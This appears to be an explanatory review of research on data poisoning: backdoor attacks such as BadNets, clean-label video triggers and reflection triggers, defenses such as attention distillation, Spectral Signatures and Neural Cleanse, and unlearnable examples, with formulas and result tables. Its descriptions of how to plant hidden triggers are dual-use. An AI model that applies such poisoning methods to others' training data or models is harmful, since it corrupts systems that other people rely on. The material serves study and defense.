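# Backdoor defenses and unlearnable training data from Fudan's trustworthy machine learning group

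## Backdoors, unlearnable data and the researchers behind this work

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data. The poisoner changes some of the data without directly altering the model, and when someone else trains on it, the model learns a fault that the poisoner chose.

Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai, have worked on two forms of data poisoning since 2020, sometimes together and always with other co-authors. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern. An *unlearnable example* is a training example altered slightly so that models trained on it perform badly on normal data. The researchers have built both backdoor attacks and defenses against them. With unlearnable examples, they have mostly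 worked on how to create them, so that people can keep strangers from training useful models on their photographs.

### A poisoned picture classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, dogs and trucks. A classifier learns from it by predicting a label for each picture. A number called the *loss* measures how wrong the prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss. One pass through the collection is an *epoch*.

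Suppose an attacker can add files to this collection. They take 250 pictures of cats, dogs and trucks, paste a small black-and-white checkerboard into the corner of each, and change the labels to "airplane". A classifier trained on the collection in the usual way learns what the ten classes look like, but it also learns that a checkerboard means "airplane". It still labels a photograph of a dog as "dog", unless the photograph has a checkerboard in the corner, in which case it labels it as "airplane".

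This is in essence BadNets, the attack with which Gu and colleagues opened the subject, according to Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. The checkerboard is the *trigger*, "airplane" is the *target class*, and 250 pictures out of 50,000 make a *poisoning rate* of 0.5%. If $x$ is the original picture, $t$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask that equals 1 in the chosen corner and 0 elsewhere, the poisoned picture is

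$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot t.$$

Two numbers describe the result. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Testers normally leave out pictures of airplanes, since the model would label them airplanes anyway. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.65% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. An owner who tests the model only on ordinary pictures sees only the clean accuracy, which looks normal. Both figures also matter for judging a defense, because a model that labels every picture "dog" has an ASR of zero but low clean accuracy.

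The example's 0.5% poisoning rate is realistic. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 at different poisoning rates, and four came close to 100% ASR at 0.5%. Two powerful attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

An attack that changes labels is easy to spot, because anyone who opens the file sees a dog labeled "airplane". A *clean-label attack* alters training examples but keeps their correct labels, so the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures of airplanes. This makes the attack harder, because the model can learn "airplane" from the airplane and ignore the checkerboard. Published poisoning rates for such attacks sometimes refer to only one class. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the target class in a video dataset with 101 classes, which is roughly 0.3% of the whole dataset if the classes are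 of similar size.

### Three people with different things in their hands

How someone can defend against poisoned data depends on what they have access to. A company that gets a trained model from a supplier it doesn't trust, for example, might have the model and a small set of clean pictures but never see the supplier's training data. Li and colleagues assume this situation in their work on attention distillation, a method of *backdoor removal*, which means changing an already trained model so that its trigger no longer works. Their defender has clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set. If the defender simply trains the model further on so few pictures, the model can fit them too closely and lose accuracy on everything else.

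A different company has no model yet and has to train one on pictures from sources that are not fully reliable. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* addresses this case, in which the defender controls every step of training but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, how many are, or whether any are. Li and colleagues give two reasons why filtering the data is hard. If the data are clean, a filter throws away good pictures for nothing. And by the time poisoned examples stand out in training, the model may already have learned the backdoor.

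The last case is a private person who wants to post a selfie. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) worry that companies collect such pictures from the internet and train commercial models on them without asking. The person can alter their pictures only once, before uploading them, and can't see the rest of the dataset or control how anyone trains on it. The altered selfie must also still look decent.

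This person is poisoning data in the full technical sense, making small changes to training data so that someone else's model fails. Here the poisoner, rather than the model's trainer, has the right to the data, but the technique works the same way in either case. The terminology can therefore be confusing. Huang and colleagues call the person who poisons the data "the defender", while in the two backdoor papers the defender is the one who trains or repairs the model. A method for learning safely from tampered data could also, in principle, work equally well for an honest company and for one that scraped people's photographs.

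An ordinary backdoor would not protect the person with the selfie. As Huang and colleagues point out, a backdoored model still works well on clean data, so the photographs would be as useful to the company as before. Older poisoning methods that aimed to reduce general accuracy lowered it only slightly in deep networks, and they often left visible changes in the pictures. Protecting the photographs required a method that would stop a model from learning from them without visibly changing them.

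### Shortcuts

Both lines of work involve *shortcuts*, which are easy cues, such as a trigger or added noise, that a model learns in place of the content. Training only reduces the loss, so a model can learn any cue that helps do this, even one that has little to do with the content.

For backdoors, Li and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the training loss into two tasks. With $\mathcal{D}_c$ for the clean examples, $\mathcal{D}_b$ for the poisoned ones, $f_\theta$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example,

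$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{clean task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{backdoor task}}.$$

The backdoor task is much easier to learn than the clean task. Airplanes come in many shapes, colours and positions, but the checkerboard trigger is always the same. In experiments with nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. This is a problem for the attacker, because a trigger that the model learns easily also shows up early in training.

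Unlearnable examples extend the shortcut to the whole dataset. A classifier normally learns a mapping from pictures to labels, $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$. Huang and colleagues want it to learn a mapping from noise to labels instead, $f:\Delta\to\mathcal{Y}$, where $\Delta$ is the set of faint patterns added to the pictures. The simplest version adds one pattern to every dog picture and another to every cat picture, so each pattern works much like a backdoor trigger for its class.

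The effects differ because the patterns cover different shares of the training data. In the BadNets example, 99.5% of the pictures have no checkerboard, so the model still has to learn what dogs look like and remains accurate on clean pictures. When every training picture carries its class's pattern, the model can reduce the loss without learning what dogs look like. Ordinary test pictures don't have the pattern, so the model's accuracy on them is close to chance.

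The shortcut account fits less well when each picture gets its own noise, because Huang and colleagues see no explicit link between noise and label in that case. They attribute the effect to the noise having already pushed the loss on each picture close to zero, which leaves the model little to learn from it. Their experiments don't show whether this is a separate mechanism or the same one described differently.

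### Who did the work

Jiang founded the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, whose topics include trustworthy machine learning, and Ma is now a member. But not all of the early work came from Fudan. The affiliations printed on four of the early papers are as follows.

| Paper | Conference | Ma's affiliation | Co-authors' affiliations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, video backdoor attack | CVPR 2020 | Melbourne | Fudan, Melbourne |
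| Li and colleagues, attention distillation | ICLR 2021 | Deakin | Xidian, Melbourne, Ant Group, Illinois (Urbana–Champaign) |
| Huang and colleagues, unlearnable examples | ICLR 2021 | Deakin | Melbourne, Peking |
| Li and colleagues, anti-backdoor learning | NeurIPS 2021 | Deakin | Xidian, Copenhagen, Illinois (Urbana–Champaign), Sony AI |

Fudan contributed to the video attack through Jiang, Jingjing Chen and the first author, Shihao Zhao, who all worked there. The three papers that founded the rest of this research came from Australia, Xidian University in Xi'an and several other places, and none lists Fudan as an affiliation.

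Ma spent a year and a half as a lecturer at Deakin University in Australia before moving to Fudan. Both 2021 conferences list him at Deakin, so he most likely moved around the end of 2021 or in 2022. The publication list of the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory fits that estimate. It has none of his 2022 conference papers, and his work on these subjects first appears there in 2023, with *Unlearnable Clusters*, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* (a backdoor-removal method), *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* and *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. Later entries include *UnSeg* (2024), on unlearnable data for image segmentation, *BackdoorLLM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, and *BackdoorAgent* (2026), on agents built from language models.

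The list is an imperfect guide to who did what. It includes papers written largely elsewhere. For instance, the three co-authors on the 2023 "cognitive patterns" paper had all given Melbourne as their affiliation on *Unlearnable Examples*. The list also omits some work, including *T2UE*, a 2025 method that makes unlearnable examples from text descriptions, although dblp's fuller bibliography, *Xingjun Ma*, lists both Ma and Jiang among the T2UE authors.

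A few names recur in the author lists that ML Anthology collects under *Ma, Xingjun*. Yige Li is first author of the attention distillation, anti-backdoor learning and neuron pruning papers and of *BackdoorLLM*. Hanxun Huang is first author of *Unlearnable Examples*, the cognitive patterns paper and a 2025 paper on finding poisoned samples in the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns from pairs of images and captions. James Bailey and Sarah Erfani, both at Melbourne when *Unlearnable Examples* appeared, co-wrote all three with him. Jiang co-wrote the video attack paper and much of the work since 2023. Only Ma co-wrote every paper named here.

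### Why the choice of attack matters

A small group of people has thus written attacks, defenses and a benchmark, and the first evidence for each defense comes from its own authors. This is normal in the field, but it means the choice of attacks in those first tests deserves close scrutiny.

An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. Defenders publish their methods, often with code, and a serious attacker will read them. If researchers test a defense only on attacks that predate it, they learn only how well it works against attackers who didn't know about it.

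Fine-pruning, a 2018 defense that removes the less informative neurons from a network and then trains it a little more on clean data, can perform poorly even without such an opponent. When Li and colleagues tried it on six attacks for the attention distillation paper, it reduced the average ASR only from 99.04% to 67.00%. Against BadNets, an older attack, the ASR was still 99.73%. They suspect this happened because the last convolutional layer of their network has few neurons, so the same ones probably served both the backdoor and the normal task. If so, a change of network was enough to make the defense fail, and an opponent looking for its weak spots could presumably do at least as well.

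A weak attack misleads in the other direction, by making a defense look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues found that an existing clean-label attack with an ASR of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 reached only 1.1% on their 101-class video dataset, so even a video defense that did nothing would have looked excellent against it.

Anti-backdoor learning relies on the loss of poisoned examples falling fast, so an adaptive attacker would look for a trigger that the model learns slowly. Li and colleagues reply that a slow trigger either stops working or needs many more poisoned examples. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves the size of these effects unknown, and two of their nine attacks slowed the fall to some extent without having been designed to. The argument still needs to be tested with a trigger designed to be learned slowly. The attention distillation paper includes an adaptive test, which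 is useful evidence, though researchers have less reason than outsiders to break their own defense.

With unlearnable examples, the party who can adapt is whoever trains on the pictures. Huang and colleagues found that random noise, with one pattern per class, ruined a model by the end of training, but a trainer could get around it by stopping at about the fifteenth epoch. Their own noise held up against early stopping. Still, a picture posted in 2021 keeps its 2021 noise and has to withstand every training method invented afterwards, whereas the two companies can switch to a better defense next year.

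## How backdoor triggers are planted in video and image models

In a clean-label attack, the trigger competes with the picture's real content, which already predicts the label. The attacker can also poison only the target class, so in a dataset with 101 classes of equal size, the poisoning rate can be at most about 1%.

Clean-label attacks are harder to spot, even with software that looks for mislabeled examples. However, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, reports that they need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower attack success rate (ASR).

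Turner and colleagues reduced this handicap in 2019 by altering the target-class pictures before adding the trigger. This made the pictures' own content harder for the model to learn from, so it relied more on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used this attack as their baseline when they moved from images to video.

### Why the image attack failed on video

Zhao and colleagues list four conditions under which image attacks are likely to fail:

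- the inputs have an extra dimension, as videos do;
- the resolution is high;
- the dataset has many classes with few examples of each;
- the attacker leaves the labels correct.

They ran Turner's attack on several datasets, poisoning 30% of the target class with a trigger that covered 1% of the frame. The ASR was 78.2% on CIFAR-10 but 43.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer pictures of each. It was 25.2% on ten classes of VOC2012, which has larger photographs. On UCF-101, a video dataset with 13,320 clips of 101 actions, the ASR was 47.2% with ten of the classes and 1.1% with all 101.

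The attack did better on ten classes of video than on ten classes of large photographs, so video alone doesn't explain the failure. The attack failed only when all four conditions held. This comparison is rough because the image and video tests used different networks. Every test kept the labels correct, so the results don't show how well attacks that change labels work on video.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

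The new attack starts from a model $F$ that the attacker has trained on clean data. The attacker puts a small patch $t$ in the corner of videos from all the other classes and adjusts its pixels until the model assigns those videos to the target class $y_t$:

$$\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(F((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t),\,y_t\big)\big].$$

Zhao and colleagues call the optimized patch a *universal adversarial trigger*. It is universal because the same patch has to work on every video, and adversarial because the attacker optimizes it to cause errors. The patch contains features that a model already associates with the target class, which in most of their tests is applying eye makeup. A model trained on the poisoned videos therefore links the patch to that class more easily than it would link an unrelated pattern such as a checkerboard.

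Before adding the patch, the attacker adds faint noise to the chosen target-class videos to make their content less useful for predicting the label. One version pushes the clean model's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, and another pushes it towards a wrong class. In both cases, the patch becomes a better guide to the label "makeup" than the makeup in the video.

The new attack had an ASR of 82.2% on UCF-101 with the same trigger size and the same 30% of the target class poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues tried ten different target classes, its ASR ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, while the baseline never exceeded 3.8%. Most of the attack's success came from the patch, which alone reached 61.1% on UCF-101 and 69.2% on HMDB-51, a dataset with 51 actions. Adding the better type of noise raised these figures to 82.2% and 81.7%. Fixed and random patterns never exceeded 4.1%,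 with or without noise.

These figures are for I3D, a network that processes the frames of a clip together. Zhao and colleagues also attacked a CNN+LSTM model, in which one network extracts features from each frame and another processes the sequence. They plot the success rates for this model without giving exact numbers, and report that the new attack was again far more effective than the baseline. Accuracy on clean videos did not noticeably fall.

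Poisoning seems to matter, although the patch might have some effect without it because the attacker designs it to fool a clean model. The ASR dropped sharply when less than 20% of the target class carried the trigger. It also dropped when more than 70% did, and was close to zero when the whole class carried it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that with so few clean videos left, the model no longer learns the natural features that the patch imitates.

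The attacker must also know the victim's architecture and have access to the training data. The attack works less well when the victim adds *optical flow*, a record of how things move between frames. In a test with 70% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was 68.5% for a model that used only the color frames, 15.2% for one that used only optical flow and 54.7% for the two combined.

### Three defenses against the video attack

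Video models commonly train on randomly cropped, rotated or sampled frames. This *data augmentation* can damage or remove a trigger, and it reduced the ASR from 82.2% to 56.3%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger is still strong, citing an ASR of 68.1% with 0.001% of the whole dataset poisoned. The 0.001% figure can't be right as printed, since that share of UCF-101 is less than one video.

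*Spectral Signatures*, by Tran and colleagues, is a method for cleaning the training data. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records the internal feature vector $h_i$ that the model computes for each example. Within one class, poisoned examples tend to have unusual features, because the model recognizes them partly by the trigger. The defender uses singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the class varies most, and gives each example the score

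$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector of the class. They then remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Spectral Signatures worked well against the video attack, removing 28 of the 30 poisoned videos in a target class that also had 71 clean ones. When the poisoned videos had the noise but no trigger, it removed only 12, so the optimized trigger made the others detectable. Zhao and colleagues answer that their attack still exceeds 40% ASR with less than 1% of the data poisoned. If they mean 1% of the whole dataset, that is about as many videos as the entire target class contains. The defense probably stopped the attack, because the two poisoned videos it missed are roughly 3% of the class, far below the 20% at which the attack began to fail.

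*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang and colleagues, checks a trained model for backdoors without needing its training data. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. In a clean model, these changes should be broadly similar in size. In a backdoored model, the target class should need an unusually small change because the trigger already provides a shortcut to it. The defender measures how far the size of each change is from the median, relative to the typical distance from the median, and treats the model as backdoored if this *anomaly index* exceeds 2.

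The anomaly index stayed below 2 for the backdoored I3D model, so Neural Cleanse missed it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the patches Neural Cleanse reconstructs affect the model's features much as their own trigger does, so the target class doesn't stand out. This is plausible, since they had built such patches for ten classes using clean models, but they tested only one backdoored model.

### Later attacks on video

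Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, dispute the claim that image attacks work poorly on video. They applied five label-changing image attacks to video by adding the trigger to every frame, and poisoned 10% of the training data. The attack success rate was above 99% for all five on UCF-101 and at least 86.73% on HMDB-51. Varying the trigger from frame to frame usually raised the rate slightly. They also propose triggers that occur naturally in video, such as lag, motion blur and compression glitches.

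The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Zhao and colleagues kept the labels correct and poisoned about 0.3% of UCF-101, whereas Hammoud and colleagues changed the labels and poisoned roughly thirty times as much. The later results refute the 2020 abstract's broad statement that image attacks are "far less effective on videos", but not its narrower finding about clean-label attacks.

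In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Penn State (2023) argue that it is impractical to assume, as the 2020 attack does, that the attacker has access to clean training data. They also argue that a trigger placed separately in each frame is vulnerable to image defenses, which can examine the frames one at a time. Their attack changes labels and alters the video's frequency components, which spreads a faint trigger over the whole clip so that no single frame contains all of it.

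Hammoud and colleagues report, on the contrary, that three early image defenses failed against triggers placed frame by frame. Whether an image defense works against such triggers probably depends on the defense. Spectral Signatures succeeded against the 2020 attack, which supports the Penn State view for at least that defense.

More recent attacks target models that generate or predict video. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts what a self-driving car will see next. The poisoned clips show a delivery rider in the earlier frames and an empty road in the later ones, so the model learns to predict a clear road when the rider appears. *BadAction* (2026) attacks an interactive video generator. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the user, after which the picture freezes.

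Ma has also co-written three papers, listed on dblp, about backdoor attacks on other tasks. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) covers models that follow an object through a video. *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022) covers models that estimate how many people are in a picture, so the attacker wants a wrong count rather than a wrong class. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2023) uses a generative approach to attack models that classify measurements taken over time.

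### Reflections as triggers

Checkerboards, stripes and optimized patches look out of place in a photograph. Many defenses assume that the trigger is a fixed, artificial pattern of this kind, which the defender can erase without harming the model's performance on ordinary pictures. In *Reflection Backdoor*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with a trigger that occurs naturally, the faint second image that appears when someone takes a photograph through glass. Ma's co-authors were at Beihang University in Beijing and at Melbourne, and no author lists a Fudan affiliation.

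Their attack, *Refool*, is a clean-label attack. It adds a second photograph $x_R$ to a target-class picture $x$,

$$\tilde{x}=x+x_R\otimes k,$$

where the kernel $k$ determines what kind of reflection it is. The reflection can be a dimmed copy in the same focus as the main scene, a blurred copy, or the doubled image that thick glass produces. The attack uses many different reflections instead of one fixed pattern. Liu and colleagues chose them from a public photograph collection by measuring how often each one led a test model to predict the target class. They did this on one set of traffic signs, then used the same reflections on four other datasets.

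The table compares Refool with Turner's clean-label attack. Both attacks poisoned 20% of the target class. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the defender cleaned the poisoned training images with reflection-removal software and retrained the model.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Turner's attack, ASR | Refool, ASR | Refool after reflection removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
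| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 3.16% | 78.03% | 91.67% | 85.01% |
| BelgiumTSC (traffic signs) | 2.31% | 46.25% | 85.70% | 77.78% |
| CTSRD (traffic signs) | 0.91% | 63.63% | 91.70% | 83.09% |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.57% | 78.67% | 81.30% | 68.42% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, ResNet | 3.27% | 55.38% | 82.11% | 36.93% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, DenseNet | 3.27% | 67.43% | 75.16% | 28.07% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in every case. The comparison with other attacks may somewhat overstate Refool's advantage, because the settings probably didn't suit every baseline. BadNets had a success rate of only 11% to 43% in these tests, although it reached 100% on CIFAR-10 in the attention distillation paper.

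Refool also withstood defenses not designed for reflections. Liu and colleagues tried a mild form of fine-tuning, retraining only the last layer of the backdoored traffic-sign model on clean pictures. The ASR of Turner's attack fell from 78.3% to 20% within one epoch, while Refool's was still above 60% after fifteen. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of Turner's attack to 8.3% after removing 60% of the neurons in the pruned layer, while Refool kept a much higher ASR until 80% were removed. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored model on any of the five datasets.

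Reflection removal is a harder test because it assumes the defender already knows what the trigger is. It barely helped on the traffic signs, but it cut the ASR by more than half on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that the natural noise in ImageNet pictures makes any trigger easier to remove. They think stronger reflections would solve this, but they didn't test it, and such reflections would presumably be easier to see. The group soon used Refool as one of the test attacks in its attention distillation paper.

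### Ten triggers in one dataset

Many defenses assume that a poisoned model contains a single shortcut to a single target class. Neural Cleanse, for example, expects one class to stand out. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when this assumption is false, for instance because several attackers have independently poisoned the same dataset. A journal version followed in 2026, according to dblp. Another group had already combined several triggers with several targets in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), but Li and colleagues tested more kinds of trigger and more defenses.

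They put ten triggers from earlier attacks into CIFAR-10, each on its own 1% of the pictures. Unlike clean-label attacks, these also changed the labels, in one of three ways: all the poisoned pictures got the same target label, each got the label of the next class in the list, or each got a random label. Averaged over the ten triggers and four network architectures, the ASR was 98.50% with a shared target, 88.04% with the next class and 86.40% with random labels.

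The triggers barely interfered with each other. On a ResNet-18 network with a shared target, they worked 97.95% of the time on average when planted together, compared with 97.96% when each was planted in a separate model. With only ten poisoned images per trigger, the average fell to 33.25%, but the Dynamic trigger still worked 90.28% of the time.

The order of poisoning mattered more. When Li and colleagues trained one model on the triggers in succession, later triggers overwrote earlier ones. A one-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the model learned BadNets, and to 2.48% after it learned Trojan. But an overwritten trigger could recover, as BadNets did when it rose from 45% back to 100% after the model learned Dynamic, perhaps because the two patterns have similar pixels.

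To test defenses, Li and colleagues returned to the version with all ten triggers present at once. Four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse, worked well when the triggers shared a target class. They did much worse with the other two labeling schemes, because every class was then a target and none stood out. Adding more triggers was therefore not enough to defeat detection without also adding target classes. Li and colleagues didn't run the detectors on a single trigger with many targets, which might have defeated them just as well.

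They also tried five ways of removing the backdoors, giving the defender 500 clean pictures. Two of these were adversarial neuron pruning, which removes suspect neurons as fine-pruning does, and the Anti-Backdoor Model, which uses interactions between triggers.

| Removal method | ASR left, shared target | ASR left, next class | ASR left, random label | Clean accuracy, shared target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
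| None | 98.21% | 82.45% | 88.33% | 93.98% |
| Further training on clean pictures | 79.85% | 70.31% | 86.28% | 91.40% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.09% | 64.26% | 80.07% | 83.00% |
| Attention distillation | 30.79% | 53.54% | 62.88% | 85.50% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.74% | 67.54% | 79.12% | 85.30% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.67% | 49.30% | 68.05% | 89.51% |

Adversarial neuron pruning is the clearest example of how much a defense can depend on the triggers sharing a target class. It left an attack success rate of under 10% when they did, but 79.12% when the labels were random. Attention distillation, the group's own method, left at least 30% in every case and lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points when the target was shared.

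Some of this failure may simply be due to the small amount of clean data. The 500 pictures are 1% of the training set, compared with the 5% assumed in the original attention distillation paper. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the removal tests on single triggers with the same 500 pictures, so the results don't separate the effect of having ten triggers from the effect of having so little clean data.

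Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods work poorly against several triggers at once, but they report more promising preliminary tests in the discussion section. In these tests, they used unlearning to expose the backdoors and then applied a second defense, such as pruning or further training. These combinations reduced the ASR to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. The researchers don't say which of the three labeling schemes they used.

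## Removing a backdoor by attention distillation

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) did poorly against ten triggers at once. It did much better in its original test, which had one trigger per model and five times as much clean data.

NAD builds on *fine-tuning*, the simplest kind of backdoor removal, in which the defender trains the finished model a little further on clean pictures. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so the training loss neither rewards nor penalizes the hidden rule. Fine-tuning therefore tends to weaken a backdoor without reliably removing it.

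### Fine-tuning twice

The defender's 5% of clean data comes to 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The repair has three steps:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the clean pictures. The copy is now the *teacher*.
2. Fine-tune the original model, the *student*, on the same pictures, with an added penalty for responding to them differently from the teacher. The teacher stays fixed.
3. Keep the student and discard the teacher.

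The names "teacher" and "student" come from *knowledge distillation*, a technique for training a small network to imitate a larger one. In NAD the two networks are normally the same size, and the goal is to repair the student.

The penalty compares *attention maps*. Each layer of an image network produces a stack of grids, called channels, in which every position corresponds to a region of the picture. If $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $F_i^l$ is the $i$-th of its $C$ channels, the attention map is the sum over channels of the squared activations:

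$$\mathcal{A}(F^l)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i^l|^2.$$

This gives a single grid showing where in the picture the layer responds most strongly. When Li and colleagues plotted these grids for a backdoored model given a picture with a checkerboard in the corner, the strongest response was at the checkerboard.

To compare the teacher's map with the student's, the defender divides each by its own length and measures the distance between the results:

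$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l,F_S^l)=\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2.$$

Because of the division, only the pattern of the response matters, and not its overall strength. Take a map with four positions, where the teacher's values are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the student's are (1, 1, 1, 9). Their lengths are 2 and about 9.17, so the normalized maps are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and roughly (0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.98). The distance is

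$$\sqrt{3\,(0.5-0.109)^2+(0.5-0.982)^2}\approx 0.83.$$

Attention values are never negative, so the distance is at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Squaring the activations increases the distance in this example. If the layer had a single channel, the student's 9 would come from an activation of 3, and without squaring the distance would be only 0.52.

The student's total loss adds this penalty to the usual classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

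$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x),y)+\beta\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}\big(F_T^l(x),F_S^l(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of clean pictures, $K$ is the number of places in the network where the defender compares maps (three in the main experiments), and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues trained the student for ten epochs.

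### Why a backdoored teacher can help

The teacher starts as a copy of the backdoored model, and neither round of training includes any pictures with the trigger, so it isn't obvious why the student should lose its backdoor.

Part of the reason is that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's backdoor. Against BadNets, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 17.18%. But NAD reduced it to 4.77%. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the student's backdoor ended up weaker than a fine-tuned model's.

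Li and colleagues think the rest comes from summing over channels. Backdoor neurons respond weakly to clean pictures, but the sum combines them with normal neurons, so the backdoor neurons still receive a training signal. As evidence, when they matched raw activations channel by channel instead of attention maps, the ASR for BadNets was 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps in the same test. Matching raw activations was worse than plain fine-tuning, presumably because it kept the student close to its original state.

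This result shows that the summing matters, but the explanation only works for backdoor neurons that clean pictures activate at least slightly. The derivative of a squared activation is proportional to the activation itself, so a neuron that outputs exactly zero gets no gradient from the attention map.

Another possibility is that the penalty mainly disrupts the model, backdoor included, and the labels on the clean pictures then restore only the normal behavior. This would fit one BadNets run, in which the student's clean accuracy dropped from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch, and its ASR was then 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, while the ASR was still only 4.21%.

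In experiments by other researchers, reported in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), plain fine-tuning also removed more of the backdoor when it disrupted the model more. They fine-tuned a BadNets model with three learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters. The lowest rate left the ASR at 100% and clean accuracy at 94.91%. The middle rate reduced the ASR to 15.66% and clean accuracy to 90.70%. The highest reduced the ASR to 5.12%, but clean accuracy fell to 32.64%.

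The teacher can also be trained from scratch instead of derived from the suspect model. When Li and colleagues did this with the 5% of clean data, distillation still removed most of the backdoors. But a teacher trained on so few pictures is a poor classifier. Against BadNets, its clean accuracy was 61.21%, and its student reached 74.53%, compared with 81.17% for the student of a fine-tuned teacher. A fine-tuned teacher has the advantage of keeping most of what the backdoored model learned about ordinary pictures.

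Fine-tuning the teacher is essential, though. The ASR fell only slightly when the untouched backdoored model was the teacher and the fine-tuned copy was the student. The student can also copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor if it trains too long, for instance for 20 epochs. Li and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on clean validation images no longer improves, which was at about the fifth epoch. Repeating the distillation several times didn't help and sometimes raised the ASR by two points.

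### The test on six attacks

Li and colleagues compared NAD with three other removal methods, giving each the same 5% of clean data. They trained a small network, WRN-16-1, on CIFAR-10 for five of the attacks and on GTSRB traffic signs for Refool. The attacker poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data.

One of the three methods was plain fine-tuning. Another was fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). It relies on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far. In the 2018 tests, pruning alone reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on face recognition, but only from 98% to 35% on traffic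 signs. *Fine-Pruning* also presents an attack that evades pruning by concentrating normal and backdoor behavior in the same neurons, and adds fine-tuning after pruning to counter it.

The last method, *mode connectivity repair*, uses clean data to train a continuous path of parameter settings between two models. The defender then picks a model partway along the path. Li and colleagues used the same backdoored model at both ends and chose the model 30% of the way along.

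The table gives the ASR left by each method, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack and trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, checkerboard | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan, small square computed from the model | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blend, random pattern over the whole picture | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
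| Turner's clean-label attack, checkerboard | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG, stripes over the whole picture | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool, reflections | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
| Average ASR | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.50% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

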